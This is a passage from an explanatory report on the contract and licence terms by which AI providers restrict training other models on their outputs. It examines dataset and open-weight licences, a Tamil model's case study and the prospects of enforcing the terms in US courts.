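OpenAI also lets customers use outputs to fine-tune models through its own service without special approval. The tuned model stays on OpenAI's computers, and the customer cannot download it.

### Buying through a cloud company

Buying access to a model through a cloud company rarely removes the developer's restrictions. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the legal page for Amazon's model-hosting service, lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude there. Customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms, in a version dated August 18, 2025, with the same competing-model clause that applies on Anthropic's API. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's Vertex AI also ban training competing models.

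Amazon sells access to the open-weight Qwen models under each model's own licence. According to the Apache Software Foundation, Hugging Face's hosted service also leaves restrictions on the use of outputs to the licence of whichever model the customer chooses.

The same review covers DeepSeek's hosted service. Customers own its outputs but must check them and label them as AI-generated if they publish them. DeepSeek also offers several models, including R1 and V4-Pro, as downloadable weights under the permissive MIT licence, and the reviewers found no restriction on the outputs of those versions. The French developer Mistral's terms vary by model. Its licence for Devstral Small places no limit on generated text, but its licence for Codestral 22B allows only testing, research and personal or evaluation use.

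### Owning an output without being free to train on it

Nearly every provider tells customers they own their outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic transfer whatever rights they have in the text, Google promises not to claim ownership, and SpaceXSI's business customers own their outputs "in perpetuity". Many people take this to mean that they can use the outputs however they like.

A customer who owns a service's outputs can publish a generated article or put generated text in an app without the provider claiming a share, but has still promised not to train certain models on that text. If the customer breaks that promise, the provider can complain about the breach but generally can't reclaim the text.

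The contracts of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI state that the provider transfers only the rights it has in the output. If machine-written text has no copyright, there may be little to transfer, and the provider's main protection is then the customer's promise to follow the terms.

Anthropic transfers its rights in the outputs "subject to Customer's compliance with these Terms", so it could argue that a customer who trained a competing model never received those rights. But the preceding lines of the same section state that the customer owns its outputs, without that condition. OpenAI's transfer is unconditional, and the wording that ConductAtlas captured from the 2026 agreement matches the 2025 version.

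SpaceXSI's business terms forbid customers from training any AI system on Grok's outputs. The company, in turn, promises not to train on business customers' inputs and outputs, subject to its disclosures and the customer's settings. By default, then, neither side may train on Grok's answers, even though one of them owns the text permanently.

### Anthropic's help article

Anthropic's help article contains three statements that do not fit together if a customer reads them literally:

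- Customers may not use its services "to train or develop AI models without our written permission".
- Customers can use outputs to train models that do not compete with Anthropic's, such as sentiment analysis tools.
- Prohibited uses include "Using Outputs as training targets for models".

A training target is the answer that a model learns to produce, like the third field in Alpaca's records. To build a sentiment classifier, a developer might ask Claude to label 10,000 product reviews as positive or negative, then train a small model with those labels as its training targets. The third statement therefore seems to forbid the usual way of building a tool that the second allows.

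Two narrower readings of "training targets" might make the text consistent, but each has a problem. If Anthropic objects only to models that imitate Claude's writing, and not to models that learn labels from it, the ban would still cover summarisation tools, which the article allows, because a model trained on Claude's summaries learns to write like Claude. If developers may use Claude's text only as input, for example by having Claude write the reviews and people label them, the tools would be allowed in principle, but developers would lose the main reason for using Claude, which is to avoid paying people for labels.

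It makes most sense to read the list of prohibited uses together with the sentence above it, which concerns models that are "competitive with Anthropic's own". On this reading, using outputs as training targets is a problem only when the new model competes. For non-competing tools, the article itself gives the written permission that the first statement requires. This reading also agrees with the Commercial Terms, whose training ban covers only competing models.

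Relying on the help article would still be risky for a customer, because it does not appear to be part of the contract. The Commercial Terms list the documents that belong to the agreement, including the Usage Policy (Anthropic's rules on what people may do with Claude), and the article is not one of them. Courts often interpret unclear wording against whoever drafted it, but a customer could not easily use that rule here because the terms also state that neither side counts as their author.

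Customers must follow the Usage Policy even if their model clearly does not compete with Claude, and Anthropic can suspend accounts for breaking either that policy or the competing-model clause. Anyone planning a commercial product would do better to send Anthropic a request describing the model and how Claude's outputs would be used to train it, and to keep the reply.

### Hard cases

The table shows how the contracts would probably apply to eight projects when the developer has no special permission. The Anthropic column also reflects the company's help article.

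| Project | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam classifier used in-house | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Barred |
| Spam classifier for sale | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Barred |
| Embedding model used in-house | Allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear | Barred |
| Embedding model for sale | Probably barred | Unclear | Probably barred | Barred |
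| Small chat model for an under-served language | Probably barred | Barred | Probably barred | Barred |
| Hosted model as judge for a new general chatbot | Barred | Barred | Barred | Probably barred |
| University chat model that nobody releases | Unclear | Barred | Unclear | Barred |
| Hosted model writes the training code for a general chatbot | Probably barred | Probably barred | Probably barred | Unclear |

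An email company might ask a hosted model to label 50,000 messages and then train a small spam classifier on the labels. OpenAI exempts this from its ban on training competing models if the company keeps the classifier to itself. If the company sells the classifier, it loses the exemption, but it could still argue that a spam filter does not compete with anything OpenAI sells. Under SpaceXSI's terms, the company would need permission from the start.

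Embedding models are a harder case because OpenAI and Google sell access to their own. OpenAI explicitly exempts embeddings, on the same condition that the customer does not distribute them. A developer who trained an embedding model on OpenAI's outputs and sold it would be a direct competitor. Anthropic allows semantic search tools, which often rely on embeddings, but does not say whether a developer could release the embedding model on its own for any purpose.

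A charity might have a hosted model write 20,000 answers, translate them into Quechua and train a small chat model for speakers who get poor results from the big chatbots. The ban still covers the translated answers, because the charity is using them to develop a model. ChatGPT is also a general chatbot that accepts Quechua, though the charity might argue that it takes no customers from OpenAI because it serves people whom OpenAI serves badly. No contract has an exception for small models, charities or neglected languages, and Anthropic's list of prohibited uses covers general-purpose chatbots. The restriction is hard to defend here, because the charity has little effect on the providers' business and its users have few alternatives.

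A hosted model that acts only as a judge still produces output, even if its verdict is just the letter A or B. A developer who uses those verdicts to choose between training examples is using both the output and the service to develop a model. That is not the case if the hosted model only scores the finished model for a published comparison. If the developer then uses the scores to decide which version to keep training, it is hard to separate testing from development.

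A university might train a chat model on a provider's answers, test it and delete it without ever releasing it, so it is hard to see whom the model competes with. But OpenAI exempts undistributed models only if they classify or organise data, which suggests it did not mean to excuse every model that stays in the laboratory. Collecting the answers may also be a problem, because OpenAI's education terms forbid extracting output "automatically or programmatically". A student who used a script to save thousands of ChatGPT answers could break the terms whatever the purpose.

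The terms have their strangest effects on training code. If Claude writes the program that trains a rival chatbot, the customer has used the service to help build a competing product, even if the training data came entirely from people. OpenAI's and Google's clauses lead to the same conclusion. All three companies allow customers to generate training code for models that do not compete with theirs. Cognition's ban on using outputs "to train artificial intelligence models" is not limited to competing models, and a generated training script is an output. Read literally, the ban would stop a customer from using Windsurf to write training code for a spam filter. Anthropic's reasons for its restrictions concern models trained on Claude's outputs, and they hardly apply to a script that loads files and adjusts weights.

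### Investment, safeguards and the fairness objection

Anthropic gives a commercial reason and a safety reason for its rules. It says that customers who train competing models on Claude's answers use its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors. It also says that a model trained on Claude's outputs lacks Claude's safety measures, and that Anthropic cannot see how people use such a model or stop them from misusing it.

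Safety may partly explain why Anthropic prohibits using Claude's outputs to train a model that can write about anything but allows using them to train a sentiment classifier. The first could help someone cause harm, while the second can only return a label. But the terms don't depend on how safe the new model is, and a rival with stricter safeguards than Claude's would still need permission. The commercial reason fits the text better, since most cases depend on whether the new model is "competing".

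Critics object that these companies trained their own models on other people's work, mostly without permission, which is also the New York Times's complaint in its lawsuit against OpenAI. They ask why others should not be allowed to train on the models' output in the same way.

Providers can reply that their customers accepted the terms before receiving any answers, while people who publish web pages may not have made any agreement with their readers. This is a good explanation of why the terms bind customers, but it does not explain why the terms are fair. It also strengthens the web authors' complaint, since nobody asked them to agree to anything.

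A better reply is that pretraining draws a little from each of a vast number of texts and produces something unlike any one of them, while distillation takes a great deal from one product to make another like it. If anyone could cheaply reproduce a new model as soon as it appeared, companies would have less reason to pay for developing one. But publishers make the same argument about chatbots, which may answer a reader's question so well that the reader never opens the article. A provider that justifies the ban by its investment has to explain why newspapers' and authors' investment deserves less protection.

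The reply is most convincing when a company trains a general chatbot on a rival's answers to win the rival's customers. It is much less convincing for the Quechua model, and hardly convincing at all for SpaceXSI's ban on training any AI system, since a business that builds a spam filter from Grok's labels isn't copying Grok.

The objection is also stronger for personal accounts than for business ones. Business customers at least get a similar promise in return, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on their content without permission. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) give the company full rights, where the law permits, to train on whatever people type and receive when they use Grok without logging in. An earlier version, xAI's consumer *Terms of Service*, barred users from developing models that compete with the company.

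## How restrictions reach shared datasets and open models

A provider's terms bind the customer who accepted them, but that customer can share a generated dataset with people who never did. Stanford published Alpaca's 52,000 examples, so people who have never had an OpenAI account can download text that an OpenAI model wrote. Whether a restriction applies to them depends on whether it comes from a service contract, a dataset licence or a model licence.

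### Contracts, dataset licences and model licences

A contract binds only the parties who agree to it, so the competing-model clause does not bind someone who merely downloads a customer's dataset.

A dataset licence can affect even people who never agreed to it. Copyright already forbids copying a protected work, and a licence permits it on certain conditions, so without the licence they may have no right to copy the data at all. But the licence is only as strong as the rights behind it, and text generated by a model may have no copyright. The dataset's makers may still hold copyright in the examples they wrote and in how they selected and arranged the rest, and EU law adds a separate right in databases. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit of dataset licences, assumes that dataset makers hold some such right but notes that this needs checking case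 by case.

An open-weight model's licence applies to people who use the weights and may also set conditions on the text they generate. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) binds anyone who uses or distributes "any portion or element of the Llama Materials", which it defines as the model and its documentation. The definition does not include outputs. The licence's conditions on outputs therefore bind a developer who runs Llama to make a dataset, but probably not someone who only downloads the dataset.

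| Instrument | Who has to follow it | Effect on a stranger who downloads the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for a hosted service | The customer who accepted it | Usually none |
| Licence on a dataset | Anyone who needs permission to copy the data | Applies as far as the makers hold rights in the data |
| Licence on a model's weights | Anyone who uses or distributes the weights | Usually none, unless the stranger also uses the model |

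### Alpaca, ShareGPT and WildChat

All three instruments applied to Alpaca. Taori and colleagues barred commercial use of the model because of OpenAI's terms, because Meta's licence for the LLaMA weights was non-commercial, and because they had not built adequate safety measures.

Stanford released the Alpaca dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows only non-commercial use, and added that models trained on it should be used only for research. Stanford's datasheet for the dataset rules out only commercial uses that compete with OpenAI. A company that trained a commercial spam filter on the data would break the licence but not the datasheet's rule.

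If the company has no OpenAI account and never accepted OpenAI's terms, the remaining obstacle is the non-commercial licence. A translation or an edited copy of the data would clearly need that licence, at least for the parts that people wrote. It is much less clear whether a model trained on the data counts as a version of it.

The ShareGPT service let many more people share outputs by publishing their ChatGPT conversations through a link. In March 2023 LMSYS, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 of those conversations to produce Vicuna. The users had accepted OpenAI's terms, but LMSYS collected the text from a third party. The group still limited its demonstration to non-commercial use, citing LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy practices.

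Vicuna 1.5, a later version, carries Meta's Llama 2 licence (Meta, 2023), which covers the weights but does not address where the conversations came from. The users wrote the prompts and may own the copyright in them, but they only shared a link and never chose a licence for training. Some conversations probably also contained personal details. Mahari and colleagues also report that a prominent Google researcher resigned over concerns that OpenAI outputs had gone into Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Google denied using data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT.

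To build the WildChat dataset, a team led by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI offered free access to ChatGPT through a public website to users who agreed to let the team collect and publish their conversations. In 2024 the team released about a million conversations, first under the institute's own ImpACT licence, which restricts some uses, and soon afterwards under ODC-BY, an open licence that requires only attribution.

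This gave WildChat a much firmer basis for publishing its users' words than ShareGPT had. But the researchers paid OpenAI for the API, so the competing-model clause applied to them directly. ODC-BY covers rights in the database as a whole and doesn't change any rights in the individual texts. Anyone else who trains a chatbot on WildChat has the researchers' permission but no statement from OpenAI on whether this is allowed.

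### What audits of dataset licences found

Developers can follow a dataset's conditions only if they know them. Mahari and colleagues examined 1,858 datasets in 44 widely used collections for fine-tuning models. Three sites that list datasets, GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, gave no licence for 69% to 72% of them. The team reduced this share to 31% by reading the papers and repositories.

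GitHub listed 29% of the datasets under a more permissive licence than their makers had chosen, and Hugging Face listed 27% that way. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data.

OpenAI's terms were the second most common "licence" in the audit, at 12.3%. Mahari and colleagues recognised that these terms are a contract and may not bind third parties, but counted them as a non-commercial licence for simplicity. That choice affects their finding that 61% of datasets released in 2023 were limited to non-commercial or academic use, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years. Much of that growth came from text generated with commercial APIs, and someone who never agreed to OpenAI's terms might not have to treat such a dataset as restricted.

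Researchers disagree about what a missing licence means. Mahari and colleagues argue that a dataset without one imposes no conditions, so developers can often treat it as open to commercial use, depending on where they work and how much risk they accept. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Label* that the owner keeps every right by default. Their view is stronger for text that people wrote, since copyright arises without any notice, but the first view is more plausible for model-written text that has no copyright.

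Later audits followed licences from datasets through models to finished applications:

- In September 2025, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive clauses, because the application's developer chose a permissive licence.
- In February 2026, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked projects labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licence. These licences require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text, but 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked it.
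- In July 2026, *Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application, and 62.3% of them included something with no declared licence. Permissive labels survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category of licence with stronger conditions survived less than 7% of the time.

In one case from the July audit, none of the 89 models trained on a dataset that barred commercial use carried that restriction forward.

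Jewitt and colleagues call this loss of conditions "license laundering". The term implies that a dataset's conditions should pass to the model, which is the unsettled question in the Alpaca example. If a trained model is not a version of its training data, a permissive label on the model may be correct. The evidence of laundering is stronger for the second step, from model to application, because an application runs the model itself. Only 4.2% of the special licences written for AI models survived that step.

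The figures also come from an unusual group, since only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. The two 2026 audits follow licence labels, so they count a dataset of GPT answers with an MIT label as permissive, regardless of what OpenAI's terms required of the person who generated it.

### Open-weight licences and training on outputs

A developer who generates data with an open-weight model has no service contract with the model's maker, but may have to follow conditions in the model's licence. These conditions have loosened since 2023.

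Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibits using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta interprets the ban in Llama 2 and Llama 3 more widely, as covering any other AI model "(LLM or otherwise)". A developer could argue that a small image classifier falls outside the wording of the Llama 2 licence because it is not a large language model, but Meta's interpretation covers it.

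With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta replaced the ban with a naming condition. Mitchell (2024) compared the two licenses in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. A developer who uses Llama's outputs to train a model and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta gives the example of a developer who generates a synthetic dataset with Llama 3.1, trains a new model on it and calls the result "Llama Xxxx". The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same clause.

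The clause sets no minimum, so a few hundred Llama answers among a million other examples would trigger it. It does not apply to a model that its developer keeps private. It also seems easy to overlook, as the name of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from a Llama 3.1 model, contains "Llama" but does not start with it.

Google took another approach with its earlier Gemma models. Its *Gemma Terms of Use* do not treat outputs as derivatives of Gemma, but they do treat a model trained on those outputs to "perform similarly to Gemma" as a "Model Derivative". Anyone who distributes such a model has to pass on Google's restrictions on use. Because the definition depends on the developer's purpose, a chatbot trained to imitate Gemma's answers would count, but a classifier trained on Gemma's labels probably would not.

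The Gemma terms also treat using a Model Derivative as agreeing to them. By that wording, someone who trained a chatbot on a downloaded dataset of Gemma's answers would accept Google's terms by using the chatbot. Llama's licence is not written to reach that far.

In 2026 both companies switched to Apache 2.0, an open-source licence with no conditions on outputs. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the change for Gemma, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists Apache 2.0 for an open-weight model that Meta released in August. The older terms still matter for datasets that developers made with the older models.

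| Model | Licence | Training another model on its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and 3 | Meta's own | Forbidden, except to improve Llama itself |
| Llama 3.1 to 4 | Meta's own | Allowed, but the name of a distributed model must start with "Llama" |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | No condition |
| Gemma before version 4 | Google's own | Allowed, but a model made to perform like Gemma inherits Google's terms |
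| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | No condition |
| Most Qwen models | Apache 2.0 | No condition |
| DeepSeek R1 and V4-Pro | MIT | No condition |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | No condition |
| Nemotron (2025 licence) | NVIDIA's own | No condition |

In its older licence for a few Qwen2.5 models, including the 72-billion-weight version, Alibaba asks developers who train on the outputs to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that neither the documentation nor the licences for Qwen models refer to Alibaba's usage policy for them, which makes the policy hard to enforce. They add that DeepSeek has used its own licence, with a list of forbidden uses, for some models. DeepSeek's release notes for R1 expressly allow developers to train other language models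 on its outputs.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 with a short policy that requires users to obey the law. A developer may therefore train a rival chatbot on answers from gpt-oss but not from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Under its 2025 licence for Nemotron, NVIDIA claims no ownership of outputs.

These licences cover the weights, but a company that hosts a model can add its own terms. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) applies trial terms and an NVIDIA agreement to the hosted copy of Meta's Apache-licensed model, although the same page suggests using it to generate synthetic data. Developers who want only the Apache terms need to run the model themselves or choose a host that adds no restriction on outputs.

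### Agaram 2.5B

A Tamil model released in October 2026 shows how these instruments combine in one project. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a model with about 2.5 billion weights, trained from scratch. The team spent roughly $13,900 in computing credits and fees on it and an earlier version. The model converses in Tamil script, in Tamil typed with Latin letters, and in English. The team released the weights under Apache 2.0 so that anyone could use them, including commercially.

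When generating training conversations, they allowed proprietary models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini to plan the work, write code and write the user's side. Only open-weight models could write the assistant's replies, and Gemma 4 wrote most of them.

Agaram learned to write like its open-weight teacher because only the assistant's replies served as training targets. The user's messages were context for those replies.

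The team then audited the conversations used to train the version that was open to the public for four days. OpenAI's Codex had written the user's side of 1,056 conversations, which the rule allowed. But Claude had rewritten 37 lines in a set of 122 fixed questions and answers about the model's identity, including some of the assistant's answers. This broke the rule, and the released model's fine-tuning data does not include that set.

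The policy for pretraining was looser. The team generally accepted any dataset that Hugging Face listed under an open licence, regardless of how the publisher had obtained or generated the text. Two datasets in the final stage of pretraining, a Tamil translation of Alpaca and Tamil Orca, contained text from proprietary models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token, so Agaram did learn from the answers in these datasets.

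The page for the Tamil Alpaca dataset lists its licence as GPL-3.0, which permits commercial use. But the dataset is a translation of Stanford's Alpaca data, which is licensed only for non-commercial use, and a translator cannot remove that condition from someone else's work. Kumaresan and colleagues therefore do not rely on the GPL label. They argue that training on a dataset neither copies nor adapts it, so its licence does not apply to the resulting model. They describe this as their position and say the law is not settled.

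The Agaram team does not apply the same argument to the two tools it used to turn scanned Tamil books into text. One is a hosted service from Sarvam AI, whose terms restrict using the output to train AI models without written permission. The other, indic-ocr, is an open-weight model that the team ran on its own machines. Its licence treats a model trained "substantially" on its output as a derivative. Both sets of terms bind the team because it used the tools, whether or not Agaram is an adaptation.

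Together, the tools produced about 175 million of the 50 billion training tokens, or 0.35%. That small share helps with indic-ocr, because it is hard to call Agaram a model trained substantially on that text, but not with Sarvam's terms, which by the team's account set no minimum. The restriction is also odd, since the service only transcribed books that other people had written. The team asked both organisations for permission and had not received it by October 26, when it released the chat model.

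### Testing Agaram's rule against the contracts

Agaram's rule separates the text a model learns to write from everything else. The providers' clauses do not draw that line.

| What the team did | Did its rule allow it? | Which terms could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Planned the work and wrote code with Claude and Codex | Yes | Anthropic's ban on using the service to build competing products, and OpenAI's ban on using outputs to develop competing models |
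| Had Codex write users' messages | Yes | The same OpenAI ban |
| Had Gemma 4 write replies | Yes | None on outputs |
| Pretrained on Tamil Alpaca | The rule did not cover it | Stanford's non-commercial licence |
| Converted scans with Sarvam's service | The rule did not cover it | Sarvam's condition on training |

The team developed a chat model using messages that Codex wrote for an imaginary user. Those messages are outputs, and OpenAI's wording makes no exception for text written as the user's side of a conversation. Databricks, a data company that resells access to Google's models, has equally broad terms, which bar customers from using any generated "data or content" to develop a similar or competing product. Anthropic's and Google's clauses restrict use of the service, so they may cover even using it for planning and coding.

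The rule would therefore protect the team only if Agaram does not compete with these companies. Agaram is small, free and made for a language that the team thinks open models serve poorly, but it is also a general chat model, and the big chatbots accept Tamil. This puts it in much the same position as the Quechua chatbot discussed earlier, which most of the contracts would probably bar.

The rule still has some value because it keeps proprietary text out of the replies that the model learns to imitate, and providers object most to models that imitate theirs. It also satisfies the line in Anthropic's help article against using outputs as "training targets", at least for the team's own conversations. But good prompts are scarce, so a developer who takes a million user messages from a proprietary model still gains a great deal.

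The contract covering Alpaca's data was between OpenAI and the Stanford group, and OpenAI's current ban, read literally, does not apply to answers generated for other customers. On that reading, the pretraining data that contained proprietary answers poses less of a contract problem than the Codex messages that the rule allowed.

To stay within the contracts, a developer would have to avoid using proprietary models for any part of building a competing model, including writing its code. Few small teams would find that practical now that coding assistants are routine. Agaram's rule is better understood as a limit on imitation that the team adopted voluntarily than as a way to comply with the terms.

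### What an Apache licence on weights clears

The Apache 2.0 license gives everyone permission to use, change, sell and redistribute a model under the copyright and patents of the people who released it. Users don't have to promise anything about the model's outputs. Because Gemma 4 uses this license, a developer who generates data with it on their own computers needs no further permission from Google to train a competing model.

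A licence covers only rights that its grantors hold. Chae and colleagues point out that standard open-source licences do not deal with rights in training data, so other owners may still make claims. Books3, an extreme example, packaged 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT label that gave nobody a right to the books.

Agaram's release includes a notice file listing the material that has separate terms, and the team was still seeking legal review. A company that builds a product on Agaram has permission under the Apache license for whatever rights the team holds in the weights. It has no permission from Stanford, Sarvam AI or the makers of indic-ocr, though it also hasn't agreed to Sarvam AI's terms.

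An Apache or MIT licence does not show how a teacher model was made. According to Chae and colleagues, developers rarely disclose in any standard form which other models' outputs shaped an open-weight model. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI collected training data from Claude without permission. A developer who generates data with one of these companies' open-weight models complies with its licence, but the licence does not show whether the allegation is true.

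Apache 2.0 was written for software, and Chae and colleagues doubt that it fits AI models neatly. It is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, and whether a model trained on another model's outputs counts as a derivative. For data generation, this uncertainty mostly favours the developer, because if the licensor has no rights in the outputs, it has none to license.

### What to record about each generated example

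Agaram's audit was possible because the team could trace which model had written which lines. Developers can make such an audit easy by attaching a record to every example when they generate it, with separate entries for the request and the answer. An invented record might look like this:

```
{
  "request": {
    "written_by": "GPT-6 Luna",
    "run_on": "OpenAI API",
    "terms": "saved copy, 2026-11-02",
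    "training_target": false
  },
  "answer": {
    "written_by": "Gemma 4 31B, revision 3f2c",
    "run_on": "own server",
    "terms": "Apache 2.0",
    "training_target": true
  },
  "edited_by": "none",
  "judged_by": "Qwen3-32B, own server",
  "source_document": "manual-118, page 4",
  "source_licence": "CC BY 4.0",
  "generated_on": "2026-11-18"
}
```

Each field records a detail that mattered in the cases above. The model's exact version matters because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, or Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, have different terms. The place where it ran shows whether a host's contract applied. Agaram's documentation is unclear on this point. According to one passage, the team generated all replies on its own machines, but another lists API fees for generating them. The "edited_by" field would have shown that Claude rewrote 37 lines, with no need for an audit. The "judged_by" field covers a hosted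 model that chose which answers to keep but wrote none of them.

Developers need to take the same care when they publish datasets that mix sources. In a separate Tamil project, *Morphology Aware Reversible Semantic Tokenization and Hierarchical Word Composition*, Murugan (2026) labels generated text as synthetic and records the teacher model, its revision and how the text was generated. The code and tokenizer are under Apache 2.0, but the dictionary material stays under a share-alike licence, which requires people who share adapted versions to use the same terms. Where a licence does not allow Murugan to republish a text, the project provides an identifier, a digital fingerprint of the file and a script to rebuild the dataset from the original source.

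## Whether the bans would hold in court

Providers' terms forbid a lot of training on their outputs, but no court has decided whether a provider can enforce such a ban. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that AI companies had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but had never sought damages or a court order. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, expect many of the terms to fail in court and think bans on developing competing models are the most likely to fail.

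Suppose a company in California buys a million answers through a provider's API, trains a general chatbot on them and sells it. To win a suit for breach of contract and get something useful from it, the provider would need to establish five points:

1. The company accepted the terms.
2. The competing-model clause covers what the company did.
3. Federal copyright law does not override the contract claim.
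4. The evidence shows that the company trained on the outputs.
5. The court's remedy reaches the chatbot, and not just the company's account.

### Why providers depend on contract

Copyright would give providers a stronger claim than a contract, because it also binds people who never agreed to the terms of use. For registered works, a US court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proof of loss, and order the destruction of infringing copies.

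Model outputs probably have no copyright in the United States, because the law requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist in its 2023 guidance. Someone who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style does not choose the rhymes or the words. The Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control to count as authors. People can still hold copyright in what they add, such as substantial edits or a creative arrangement of generated passages.

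The courts have agreed. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture, naming his software as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The appeals court did not decide how much human guidance is enough to make a person the author, because Thaler had given up the argument that he was the author himself.

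Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, concludes that if outputs have no copyright, using them for distillation cannot infringe it. Even if some outputs were protected, providers would struggle to claim infringement, because the rights would come from the customer's creative contribution and most providers have transferred any rights of their own to the customer.

Henderson and Lemley think model weights have the same weakness, because an automated process sets the billions of numbers and the result works like a procedure, which copyright does not protect. This also affects licences for open-weight models. If nobody owns a copyright in Llama's weights, Meta cannot enforce its naming rule by withdrawing permission to copy them, and must rely on the contract instead.

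### Accepting the terms and breaking them

US courts usually enforce online terms if the customer clicked to accept them, and generally refuse if the terms were only linked somewhere on the site. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained that pages fall in between if a notice near the sign-in button tells users they are agreeing to terms.

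API customers have to create an account, so they will rarely be able to deny that they accepted the terms. Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, defeated Meta's contract claim in January 2024 because it had gathered public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in, but developers need an account to collect API answers.

The second point depends on what "compete" means, which the contracts don't make clear. A general chatbot sold to the public competes on any reading, but a court would find it harder to decide whether a radiology classifier or a Quechua chatbot does.

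A lawsuit between two legal research companies may show how judges read such restrictions. Fastcase sued Alexi in a federal court in Washington on November 26, 2025 for breach of contract and trademark infringement. According to Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database*, Alexi's licence covered only internal research by its own lawyers. Fastcase alleges that Alexi used the database to train a commercial research product that competes with it. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) reports that Alexi denied any breach before the suit began. Court opinions have no copyright in the United States, so this too is largely a dispute about training a rival product on text that nobody owns. But Fastcase and Alexi made a specific agreement, whereas most of an AI provider's customers only click to accept standard terms.

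### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract law in the United States is state law, which a federal statute can override, or preempt. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts state-law claims to rights equivalent to copyright, so that states cannot grant exclusive rights in things that Congress left free, such as facts.

Courts use a two-part test to decide whether copyright law preempts a claim. The material must be of a kind that copyright deals with, such as text or pictures, and the claim must protect a right like those of a copyright owner, mainly the rights to copy, adapt and distribute. A claim is not preempted if it requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

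Most courts also apply preemption to text that isn't copyrighted, so a provider probably could not avoid it by arguing that nobody owns the outputs. No court has ruled on this for machine-written text. Courts disagree about whether a contractual promise is itself an extra element that saves a claim from preemption.

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the leading case for providers. ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings and sold them on CD-ROM. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap consumer version, whose licence forbade commercial use, and resold the listings online. Copyright didn't protect the listings, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, enforced the licence because a contract restricts only the people who made it, while copyright restricts everyone. A court that follows *ProCD* would probably also enforce a ban on training competing models,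 since the provider is likewise selling unprotected text to customers who have agreed to limits on its use.

The Second Circuit in New York takes a different view. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, did not own the lyrics but accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court held in 2022 that Genius was trying to control copying and adaptation, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley consider the case almost identical to a dispute over distillation.

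*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) goes further. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for collecting public posts and selling them, against X's terms. William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, did not rely on the wording of Section 301. He asked instead whether enforcing the terms would obstruct the aims of copyright law, a test known as conflict preemption, and found that it would in three ways:

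- X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, yet X claimed an owner's right to keep others from copying them.
- The terms would cancel fair use, the rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission.
- The terms would restrict material that Congress had left free for anyone to use, such as user names and likes.

According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling*, Alsup also relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit case about LinkedIn, in which the judges warned that letting companies decide who may collect public data they do not own could create "information monopolies".

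Henderson and Lemley argue that all three conflicts arise with AI outputs. By enforcing a ban, a provider would control text that it has told its customers they own. It would also deny them the fair-use argument that AI companies make when they train on books and websites.

### The providers' replies

Bright Data collected posts that were already public, whereas a model produces an answer only when a customer asks for it. Enforcing the clause would not remove anything from public circulation, since everyone else could still use the same facts and ideas.

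Providers could also rely on how Alsup limited his ruling. He was concerned with terms that a platform imposes on hundreds of millions of users, which he contrasted with a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate. A large bank that bargained over its agreement with Anthropic would find it hard to use his reasoning, though it would be easier for a small company that accepted the standard terms online.

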